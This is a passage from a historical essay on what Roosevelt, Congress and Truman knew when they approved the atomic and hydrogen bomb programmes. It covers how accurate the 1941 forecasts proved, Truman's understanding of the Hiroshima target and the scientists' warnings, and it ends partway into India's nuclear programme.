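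Briggs put the British report in his safe, but he had not kept it from Bush. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, received a draft from their London office within days of the disappointing July review. It impressed them because it contained a specific plan from scientists they respected. The harm was that physicists who could have corrected the American work did not see the report. The Smyth Report, perhaps ungenerously, mentions Oliphant only for prompting one of many informal discussions. Bush had the draft in July but did not take it to the president until October, and several physicists pressed him to move faster in the meantime.

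Bush gave the third Academy review the narrower job of working out a bomb's critical mass and destructive power. The committee reported on 6 November that a fission bomb was "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be" (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. A separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and the other work about $30 million, and bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years.

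The committee was less sure about the damage. It calculated that each kilogram of uranium would release the energy of about 300 tons of TNT, then divided that figure by ten to estimate the damage, because it expected such a fast explosion to waste much of its energy as heat. At that rate, the 64 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb would have done the damage of about 1,900 tons of TNT. The committee knew that the British physicist G. I. Taylor did not make this reduction, but it had not seen his calculation and preferred the cautious figure.

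The review was a real check on the British numbers, but it was not fully independent. According to the Smyth Report, the reviewers did not have the British report, so the two countries reached their conclusions separately. But the reviewers cited a secret British manuscript on the efficiency of the explosion, had heard of Taylor's result, and included Lawrence, whom Oliphant had already briefed.

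### The meeting of 9 October 1941

Without waiting for the review, Bush went to see Roosevelt and the vice-president, Henry Wallace, on 9 October. He summarised the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without coming back for permission. Roosevelt said he would find the money.

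Roosevelt's approval was better designed than Churchill's. He may have understood the bomb no better than Churchill did, but he committed only to finding out more and left the expensive decision for later.

Roosevelt also limited policy discussion to himself, Wallace, Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant, none of whom came from the State Department. When Bush asked about adding the navy secretary, Roosevelt said no. Five months later, *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) confirmed that this group was handling "general policy" and "international relations", while others handled the technical work.

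At the same meeting, after Bush mentioned that British scientists also gave advice on how to use the weapon, Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not. Bush then told them not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord, citing Bush's diaries, says that one aim was to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton. He thinks excluding the scientists was a large mistake, because they did much of the most insightful thinking about the weapon while the politicians spent very little time on it. He adds that the government could have commissioned their advice without following it. The British example suggests that access alone might not have achieved much, since Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill and neither took his advice.

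After October the initiative lay with Bush. The Smyth Report says he decided that the chance of a wartime bomb justified an "all out" effort. Conant announced the effort on 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, to a uranium section that Bush had not formally consulted. Ten days later Bush got the policy group's approval from Wallace and Stimson, as Marshall and Conant were absent. He estimated that the pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars.

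Roosevelt's part is harder to see. Bush sent him the third review on 27 November, and he returned it on 19 January with a handwritten note saying "I think you had best keep this in your own safe". In March he wrote that time was "very much of the essence" and that he had no objection to the army taking over if it could guarantee absolute secrecy (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). On 17 June Bush sent him the plan for full-scale plants, and Roosevelt initialled it. These notes show that he wanted the bomb quickly and quietly, but hardly anything about what he thought it would do. This gap is weak evidence of ignorance, since he kept no diary and rarely explained himself.

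Bush was at least aware that there would be questions later. Those at the December meeting understood that international relations were the president's business and that Bush would deal only with technical liaison. A year later Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked that the president give instructions "at the appropriate time" on the post-war position.

### How the money passed through Congress

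Ord dates full commitment from September 1942, when Groves took charge and the project received top priority. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before that and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. Nearly all of the $15 million must have been spent after Bush's October meeting, because the projects approved by November 1941 cost so little.

At first the army used money that Congress had already voted for other purposes, mainly for its engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". By 1944 that was no longer enough, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush went to see the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and its two party leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) lists four senators who also knew: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. As Groves remembered it,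 the House leaders approved "without reservation". The army would tell Rayburn where in the bill it had hidden the money, and the three leaders would ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

The hidden sum in 1944 was $800 million. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says she found no real discussion of it in the floor debates. Rayburn later said that he had never heard of Bush before the meeting, and Thomas wrote in his memoirs that the word "fission" was new to him. These men could not judge the physics, and Bush did not think they needed to. In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, Bush wrote that successful politicians know whom to trust, and that the leaders of Congress had trusted Stimson.

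Other members noticed the spending anyway, because a project with 120,000 workers was difficult to hide. *Manhattan district* (Patterson, 1945), a memorandum to Stimson from his under secretary, Robert Patterson, describes the trouble that February. Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several questions. The subcommittee did not object. But Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who liked to visit army sites to look for waste, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know what the project was, but that Bush and the best industrial companies supported it. If he was telling the truth, he did not know what he was paying for, even though he supervised the Expediting Production fund, which supplied much of the money.

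Engel's colleagues suggested showing him a rough breakdown of the spending on land, roads and housing, and Patterson thought that would satisfy him for a while. Those were things a congressman could check. Engel eventually got a tour of the Tennessee plant, and Groves wrote that the visitors asked whether the site needed more money. (Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.)

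Keeping the project secret from Congress also meant that officials would have to justify the spending later. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. Members of Congress who had known the project's purpose from the start might not have needed to see the bomb demonstrated.

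### How good were the forecasts?

The table compares the 1941 forecasts with what happened. Ord worked out the figures for the MAUD report's costs and yield, and the Academy comparisons use his totals.

| Forecast | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 plant, MAUD report | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Uranium-235 plant, third Academy review | $50–100 million | At least $870 million |
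| Running cost per bomb, MAUD report | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| Explosive yield, MAUD report | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Material for the first bomb, MAUD report | End of 1943 | Summer 1945 |
| First bombs, first Academy review | Hardly before 1945 | Summer 1945 |
| Bombs in quantity, third Academy review | Late 1944 to late 1945 | Summer 1945 |

The MAUD report underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40 and its running cost by a factor of about 70. Part of the error in running cost comes from the size of the bomb, as the Americans put five or six times as much uranium into each one as the British had planned. The error in plant cost is harder to excuse, because the British estimate was for a plant producing a kilogram a day, about the same rate as the American plants reached by the end of the war, when they were producing enough for one 64-kilogram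 bomb every two months. The more cautious Academy reviewers still underestimated the cost by a factor of between 9 and 17.

The physics was much better. Ord takes the MAUD estimate of the yield as 3,600 tons, about a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb's actual yield. The committee's own figure was 1,800 tons, about a seventh. Most of the gap again comes from the larger size of the actual bomb, since the committee's figures work out at about 160 tons per kilogram and the Hiroshima bomb produced about 200.

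Anyone relying on researchers' forecasts should therefore ask what is being forecast. These physicists predicted well what a kilogram of uranium would do, but they were bad at estimating the cost of factories of a kind nobody had built. Their confidence was not much of a guide to their accuracy. The reviewers who missed the importance of the bomb in May 1941 predicted its date correctly, while the British, who saw its importance, were more than a year and a half too early. This is only one project, though, and the predicted dates were fairly accurate partly because the government kept paying. Ord points out that the Americans could put more money into either type of bomb whenever its timetable slipped. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have had to miss the date.

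Bad cost estimates did less harm than they might have, because Roosevelt had not approved the whole project based on them. Bush wanted four or five million dollars for pilot plants in December 1941. By May 1942 Conant was talking about $500 million to take all five production methods to full scale. That December Bush asked the president to request at least $315 million from Congress. Roosevelt could have stopped at each step, but he would have had to rely on the same few people, who by then had good reasons to continue. An accurate estimate of nearly two billion dollars in the summer of 1941 might well have ended the project, and a project of that size would have been far beyond what Britain could attempt alone.

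In May 1942 Conant asked whether atomic bombs would decide the war or merely add to the existing weapons, a question he thought mattered more than any of the estimates. The government should spend virtually without limit on the bombs only if they would decide the war. The Smyth Report records that nobody knew the answer. The government went ahead the following month with a plan that put the explosion at the equivalent of several thousand tons of TNT.

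## What did Truman know when the bombs were dropped?

When Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, less than four months before the first atomic bomb was used, nobody had told his successor, Harry Truman, what the Manhattan Project was for. As a senator, Truman had run a committee that looked for waste in war contracts, and in 1943 Stimson had persuaded him to leave the project's plants alone. On the evening Truman took office, Stimson told him only that the government was developing an explosive of extraordinary power. According to the history site Not Even Past, Truman had only "the barest hint" of the weapon for almost two weeks.

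### The briefing of 25 April

Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April, and each had written a paper. Stimson's three pages were mostly about consequences. He called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" and wrote that a single one could destroy a whole city. He warned that America could not keep its monopoly indefinitely and that, if nobody controlled the weapon, "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". So within a fortnight of taking office, Truman had in writing much of what Anderson and Bohr had tried to tell Churchill.

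Groves's much longer paper, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), covered the physics, the factories, the uranium supply and the schedule. Groves estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He expected the first uranium bomb to be ready about 1 August, without a test, and the second before the end of the year. Bombs using plutonium, an element made from uranium in reactors, might follow every ten days from late August if a test in July went well. The project had spent $1.49 billion by the end of March. Groves warned that misuse of atomic energy could "lead our civilization to annihilation", but concluded that the United States must keep its lead. He gave the target as Japan and did not name a city.

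The paper contained little about radiation, and Groves would have been a poor source on the subject. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of the original documents, includes a memo of 30 July in which Groves wrote that troops could enter the area of the explosion within half an hour. At the end of August he was still dismissing reports of radiation sickness from Japan as propaganda, although Frisch and Peierls had described the danger of radiation in 1940.

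It is harder to tell how much Truman absorbed. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, doubts that anyone could have digested 23 pages of such unfamiliar material so quickly. Groves and Truman both left recollections, but neither is strong evidence. More than a decade later, Groves remembered Truman constantly interrupting and complaining, "I don't like to read papers". The historian Peter Kuznick cites Truman's recollection that he had shared Stimson's fear of the bomb's power.

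By early June Truman evidently understood that the bomb might give him leverage, although Hamby writes in *Truman and the Bomb* that it stayed at the back of his mind until the test in July. On 21 May he told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until after the test. On 6 June he and Stimson agreed that any atomic partnership with the Soviet Union would depend on concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. When he read the full report of the test on 21 July, he told Stimson it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence".

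### A decision carried by momentum

By the time of the briefing, the air force had formed and trained a special bomber group, and its first units were about to go overseas. In February, the high command had chosen the Pacific island of Tinian as their base. A committee to choose target cities met two days after the briefing. If Truman did nothing, these preparations would continue and end with an atomic bomb being dropped on Japan.

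The plan to use the bomb had enough momentum to go ahead unless Truman acted to stop it. Wellerstein's book on Truman, *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), makes this the centre of its account of 1945. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) quotes the book's description of the project as "essentially self-sustaining" and sums up Truman's main contribution as inaction. Groves had already described Truman's role as one of "noninterference", and Groves's biographer Robert Norris had called the president's decision "a decision not to override previous plans".

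In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder connects Truman's assent to the political scientist Warner Schilling's argument that presidents decide as little as they can in order to keep their options open. Schilling was writing about Truman's later decision on the hydrogen bomb, and his argument fits that decision better than it fits 1945. Truman showed little sign of trying to keep his options open that summer, and he seems to have regarded the main question as settled.

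The order to drop the atomic bombs required little from Truman. The air force's commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city, so they asked Marshall for formal authorization. Groves wrote the draft, and Stimson and Marshall approved it at the Potsdam conference. In *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, Handy (1945), the acting chief of staff, ordered the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. More bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Handy cited the approval of Stimson and Marshall, but mentioned the president only in a paragraph about who could release information. Wellerstein has found no record from the time showing that Truman saw the order.

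Not Even Past points out that a memo Stimson sent Truman on 30 July was about the press statement the White House would issue after the first bomb. Truman wrote on the back, "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2." He was releasing the statement, but some biographers have looked for his decision to use the bomb in this note. David McCullough, in his 1992 biography, took it for the final go-ahead.

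### Kyoto and the "purely military" target

Truman intervened once before Hiroshima, to support Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list. The target committee wanted large urban areas more than three miles across. Because the bomb might miss, it advised against aiming at a small military site unless the site was within a much larger area subject to blast damage. In May it ranked Kyoto, a city of over a million people and the old imperial capital, first and Hiroshima second. Stimson told Groves at the end of the month that he would not allow an attack on Kyoto. Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind, and still complained of "interference" in an interview around 1963.

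Stimson last discussed the bombing of Kyoto with Truman at Potsdam on 24 July. According to his diary, he argued that such a "wanton act" might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. Truman wrote the next day that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". They would not drop it on the old capital or the new one, he wrote, and the target would be "a purely military one".

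Stimson recorded a conversation about post-war strategy, while Truman recorded one about sparing civilians. Hiroshima was a large city with a military base, and fewer than a tenth of the casualties there were military.

### Wellerstein's argument

Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, sets out an explanation that he considers "more likely than not". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Truman meant what he wrote in his journal. He believed that Hiroshima was a military base.
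2. He got that idea from the argument over Kyoto. Stimson played up the contrast between the two places, and Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a base.
3. Nobody corrected him before the attack. He learned the truth on 8 August, when Stimson brought him the first damage reports and an aerial photograph.
4. He did not expect a second bomb within days, and nobody warned him about Nagasaki.
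5. When he stopped the bombing on 10 August, he was making his first properly informed decision about the weapon.

Truman could easily have missed that two bombs would be ready in early August. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram saying that the first bomb "of tested type", meaning the plutonium bomb, should be ready about 6 August and the second about the 24th. The telegram left out the uranium bomb, which was untested and would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. To work out that both were coming, Truman would have had to combine the telegram with a date in Groves's paper from three months earlier.

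The halt is also well documented. On 10 August Groves reported in a memo that the next bomb would be ready early, for use within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to drop it "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

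*A “purely military” target?* (Wellerstein, 2018) also uses drafts of Truman's 9 August radio address as evidence of what he believed about Hiroshima. The second draft called Hiroshima "purely a military base" and said the government had not wanted to kill women and children in this first attack. The final version dropped "purely" and said only that the government had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". Truman worked on the drafts, and their wording is close to that of his journal. Wellerstein calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

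The evidence may be weaker than that. "Purely" was still in the fifth draft, which borrowed from a letter dated 8 August. In his address on the evening of the 9th, Truman still called Hiroshima "a military base", a day after he had seen the photograph. If he could say that in public when he knew better, the earlier drafts are weaker evidence of what he believed. For the same reason, it is hard to accept Ross's summary that Truman probably believed the description when he gave it. The journal is better evidence because Truman had less reason to mislead anyone in it, although Wellerstein allows that he may have kept it as raw material for public statements.

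### The case that Truman knew enough

Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made "a real decision" between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. He certainly heard about alternatives. On 13 June Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, advised him in writing to promise that the Japanese could keep their emperor, because silence would prolong the war and cost many lives. The draft surrender demand that reached Truman contained such a promise, but the version that he, Churchill and the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek issued from Potsdam omitted it. Other historians, such as Herbert Bix, doubt that the promise would have brought surrender, but Truman almost certainly knew he was choosing a harder line.

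That shows he understood the strategic choice fairly well, but not that he knew what the bomb would hit. Truman could have understood what he was doing when he rejected softer terms and still misunderstood the target list.

The evidence about cities fits Wellerstein's argument less well. Stimson had written in April that one bomb could destroy a whole city. On 6 June he told Truman that he was uneasy about area bombing, but also that he worried the air force might bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. Since a military base alone would not provide much of a background, the exchange suggests that Truman had reason to expect a city as the target.

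The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, had agreed a week earlier that the best target was a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". James Byrnes, who represented Truman on the committee, could have told him this.

Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank think the journal entry means Truman either did not understand the bomb's power or was deceiving himself about the targets. The first half of the entry makes the first explanation unlikely. In the transcription in DocsTeach's *July 25, 1945* (1945), Truman notes that the test dug a crater 1,200 feet across and knocked men down 10,000 yards away. Anyone who took those figures seriously should have expected a bomb dropped anywhere near a Japanese town to hit civilians as well as soldiers and sailors, but Truman was describing an empty desert and may never have applied the figures to an inhabited place.

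Self-deception is more difficult to rule out. If Truman wanted to believe that he had spared women and children, he probably would not have asked how many lived near the target. *Meditations* summarises J. Samuel Walker's view that no evidence shows Truman was particularly concerned about Japanese casualties before the bombings. That is consistent with Truman never having asked, though his journal suggests that he at least wanted the answer to be comfortable. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, supports Wellerstein. In a 1949 statement that Kuznick uses, Leahy recalled Truman telling him that they would hit only military objectives. Truman was therefore saying this to a close colleague as well as writing it down, but he could have been sincere and still have avoided finding out whether it was true.

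Truman may also have ordered the halt because peace was close. Japan's first offer of surrender reached Washington on 10 August, which gave him good reason to take control of the bombing whatever he had believed about Hiroshima. According to Wallace's diary, pity was part of the motive, but the diary does not show that Truman had only just learned who lived in the city.

The claim about the second bomb therefore seems sounder than the claim about Hiroshima, which is perhaps slightly more likely to be true than not. Truman had heard enough by June to know that the bomb was meant for a city, but nobody seems to have plainly told him this when it mattered. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki, which killed at least 39,000 people immediately, if senior officials had kept control of the bombs instead of leaving delivery to Groves. Robert Maddox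 disagrees because he thinks Japan's hardliners would have explained away a single bomb.

### What happened to the scientists' warnings

Szilard, who had helped to start the American project with Einstein's letter, tried to reach the president again in the spring of 1945. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, encouraged him to send it. Just afterwards, a colleague told Szilard that Roosevelt had died. Szilard knew many people who knew Roosevelt, but he later wrote that Truman "didn't seem to move in the same circles".

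Szilard asked the White House for an appointment, and Truman's staff sent him to Byrnes. They met at Byrnes's home in South Carolina on 28 May. Szilard feared that using the bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Byrnes thought that a show of American power would make the Russians more manageable. He also disliked Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy. The warning did not reach Truman through Byrnes, though Byrnes was then about as close to Truman as anyone outside the White House.

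Szilard also met Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, but failed to persuade him that the United States should not bomb Japanese cities, according to Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*.

In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, produced what became known as the Franck Report. Franck's group, which included Szilard, opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in the desert or on "a barren island". They expected an arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after America revealed the weapon, and thought that using it first in war would make international control much harder to achieve. (Control failed after the war in any case.)

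Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note that raised doubts about it. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi) recommended early military use of the bomb, but also recommended that the government tell its main allies first. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb at the "earliest opportunity".

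Many of the scientists, whether or not they supported Franck, wanted the government to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. The committee agreed with them on this one point, and at the same meeting on 21 June it recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at Potsdam. Five days later, Stimson's assistant George Harrison wrote to remind Stimson of the scientists' objections to military use. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual force.

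On 27 June, Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, took up another part of the scientists' case by proposing to give Japan a preliminary warning. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard made this proposal to Truman in person. Bard later denied doing so, and Burr notes that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

Szilard's last attempt was a petition dated 17 July. By Burr's count, about 68 of the project's scientists signed it. It asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms and consider the arms race that might follow military use of the bomb, but it did not rule out such use. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it. The petition ended up in the files of Stimson's aides, in the same folder as the Franck Report and the scientific panel's advice to use the bomb.

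Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, whose study Langosco reviews, conclude that to affect such decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco is not convinced by so strong a claim, and the events of June 1945 give another reason to doubt it. Eminent physicists had given Stimson's office conflicting advice, and the four it had formally consulted favoured using the bomb. An official could therefore have deferred to scientists and still bombed Hiroshima. Truman had already received the warning about an arms race in Stimson's paper on 25 April. No document shows that anyone presented Franck's proposal for a demonstration to him.

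## Did later weapons programmes begin with leaders or with laboratories?

Researchers proposed the hydrogen bomb, India's first nuclear explosive, the Soviet plan to use molecular biology to make weapons, and the American X-ray laser. Some of them found politicians who already wanted something similar. Congress was looking for an answer to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, and Ronald Reagan wanted a defence against missiles before he heard about X-ray lasers. Researchers in India had to wait much longer for a politician to agree.

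### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The fuel in the 1940s designs was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is cheap and easy to obtain. Deuterium has to reach hundreds of millions of degrees to ignite, so the designers planned to heat it with an atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that by early 1944 physicists at Los Alamos feared the deuterium would lose heat too fast. Adding tritium, another form of hydrogen, would help, but tritium was extremely hard to make. Edward Teller nonetheless told Washington that October that the weapon should be feasible "a relatively short time" after the first atomic bomb, with about a hundred scientists and technicians working on it.

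In May 1945, with Truman's representative James Byrnes present, Oppenheimer told the Interim Committee that a hydrogen bomb might equal 10 to 100 million tons of TNT. But Truman apparently did not hear of the bomb, known as the "Super", until early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

By then people were campaigning for the Super. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the bomb programme, urged an all-out effort in a memo to its chairman, David Lilienthal (Time's *A Matter of Energy*). Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez wanted a new reactor to make tritium. Teller met Enrico Fermi's flight from Italy at Chicago airport to tell him about the Super, then hurried to Los Alamos to brief visiting congressmen.

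Oppenheimer, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists, wrote to James Conant that the technical prospects for the hydrogen bomb were not much better than they had been seven years earlier, but that "two experienced promoters", Lawrence and Teller, were now at work. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, quotes his complaint that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had been trying "to find something tangible to chew on" since Truman announced the Soviet test. He didn't think it made sense to oppose studying the weapon, but he worried that people saw it "as the way to save the country and the peace".

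### What the scientists agreed on

The advisers met from 28 to 30 October 1949 and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two outside physicists. Robert Serber, one of the physicists, spoke for Lawrence but argued only for a reactor. He was already convinced that the Super, as then conceived, would never work, and was glad not to have to discuss it. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, said the Super's main advantage would be psychological.

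The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once one did, designers could make the explosion larger by adding deuterium, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

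The committee said a Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. Those figures follow from a standard rule about blast. The radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, so the area A grows as

A ∝ E^(2/3)

A thousandfold increase in energy therefore increases the area destroyed a hundredfold, and a hundredfold increase in energy increases it about 21 times. A hundred ordinary atomic bombs, well spread out, could destroy as much area as one very large Super. This supported one of the committee's main arguments, that America's existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. The committee was unsure whether the Super would cost less for the area it destroyed.

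Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional promise not to build what they said might become a weapon "of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect another country's test. The one absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written that he would need to hear good arguments before he found the courage to recommend against going ahead.

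The committee said no, but it also recommended producing more material for atomic bombs, developing smaller weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosters", atomic bombs strengthened with a little fusion fuel.

The experts advising Truman on the hydrogen bomb barely differed on its feasibility, although the usual account has him choosing between rival groups. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, put the chance of success at better than 50-50, as had the committee opposing him. In their own memorandum, which Lilienthal (1949) sent to Truman in November and which appears in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the commissioners gave the same odds, estimated that the work would take at least three years, and warned that perhaps ten of the bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. Three commissioners advised against the weapon, while Strauss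 and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and go ahead if that failed.

The disagreement was about consequences. Dean thought that renouncing the weapon might give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Strauss doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back for moral reasons. The advisers replied that building it would not deter the Russians from doing the same. Physicists had no special authority on these questions, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, said that Oppenheimer's group had gone far beyond its competence. The same objection applied to Teller and Lawrence, but McMahon doesn't seem to have raised it. Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the wartime project's official history, voted against the weapon but told Truman that he lacked special competence on such questions and recommended an early review in case he was wrong.

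Galison and Bernstein show that most of the scientists changed sides on the Super, some more than once, so a president would have had trouble identifying the most reliable one. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and were supporting work on it again by 1947. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. Teller's position was the most consistent, but he had also been optimistic throughout.

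The odds everyone accepted may have been too high for the weapon they were discussing. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) still left open whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". The committee's forecast came true because Stanislaw Ulam and Teller came up with a working design early in 1951, using an idea that none of the forecasters had in 1949. The first full test followed in November 1952.

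### Truman's seven minutes

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, the defence secretary Louis Johnson and the secretary of state Dean Acheson. Acheson made an effort to hear the other side. His atomic energy adviser, Gordon Arneson, recalls in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990) that Acheson talked at length to Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal. They did not persuade him. After an hour and a half with Oppenheimer, Acheson complained that he had not understood a thing and asked how anyone could expect "a paranoid adversary to disarm by example" (WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*).

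In January 1950 the government's main scientific advisers, who opposed the hydrogen bomb, had no chance to answer the main paper against them. The Joint Chiefs completed that paper, a critique of the advisers' views, on the 13th. The Chiefs did not want a crash programme, but they wanted to find out quickly whether the weapon was feasible, and they thought it folly to call one weapon more moral than another. Louis Johnson sent the critique directly to Truman, bypassing Lilienthal and Acheson, as Oxford University Press recounts on its blog. When Lilienthal asked if he could show it to Oppenheimer's committee, he learned that Truman regarded it as confidential.

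Congress heard even less of the argument. When the Joint Committee discussed policy on 20 January, the only witnesses were military representatives. Teller had convinced members who visited Los Alamos that the Super was at least theoretically feasible, and they assured their colleagues that it was. McMahon also sent Truman a letter, apologising that it was the longest he had ever written him (McMahon). According to Arneson, Truman refused to let the letter hurry him, though History Today quotes Truman complaining that the military was "blitzing" him into the decision.

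On 31 January Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met to agree on a recommendation. Arneson's draft paper proposed that the commission find out whether the weapon would work and that Truman put off any decision on producing it. Johnson had the second proposal removed. Lilienthal argued that the government should first examine its complete reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson found little to disagree with, but said the pressure from Congress was too great to delay the decision.

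Then they went to see Truman. According to Arneson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and cut Lilienthal off by saying "We'll go ahead". In an Oxford University Press account, he asked "What the hell are we waiting for?" Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Arneson had attended the earlier meeting but seems to have heard about the White House conversation from others, so his wording is not very reliable. Still, both accounts describe the meeting as a formality, and Arneson thought Truman would have gone ahead whatever his advisers recommended.

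Truman had the advisers' report and the commissioners' memorandum for more than two months before the seven-minute meeting, so his approval was better informed than the meeting's length suggests. They described the weapon's size, the odds of success and the main objections in fairly plain English. If he did ask whether the Russians could build it, that was the right question for someone who had decided that everything else depended on the answer. The commissioners had already told him that the Russians probably could, in about the same time as the Americans. There is much less evidence that he ever considered Lilienthal's question.

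In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort (The New York Review of Books) and told the commission to prepare to produce thermonuclear materials in quantity. Roosevelt had made production of the atomic bomb wait for an answer on whether it was feasible. Truman took the same approach for about six weeks, but abandoned it five months before Los Alamos reported that it still didn't know whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible.

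Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged a quarter of a century later in his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. Even if York was right, Truman may have understood the advisers and simply disagreed with them about the Russians.

### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

The physicist Homi Bhabha founded India's atomic programme and answered directly to the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. In 1951 he told Nehru's cousin that he was not planning a bomb because "the old man won't let me" (The Wire). Nehru had approved atomic energy but forbidden a weapon. It was hard to develop atomic energy without moving closer to a weapon, because a reactor programme that reprocesses its fuel also produces plutonium.

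China tested a bomb in October 1964, a few months after Nehru died. Bhabha went on the radio and said that a ten-kiloton explosion would cost about $350,000. This was roughly an American price for explosives used in civil engineering, and it excluded the reactors, the plutonium plant and any means of delivery. According to a passage from George Perkovich's history quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he also told the Americans that India could produce a device in 18 months if it went all out, or in six with an American blueprint. India tested its first device more than nine years later, but it had not gone all out, so the delay is not a fair test of Bhabha's estimate. Still, no minister could have checked the estimate when he made it.

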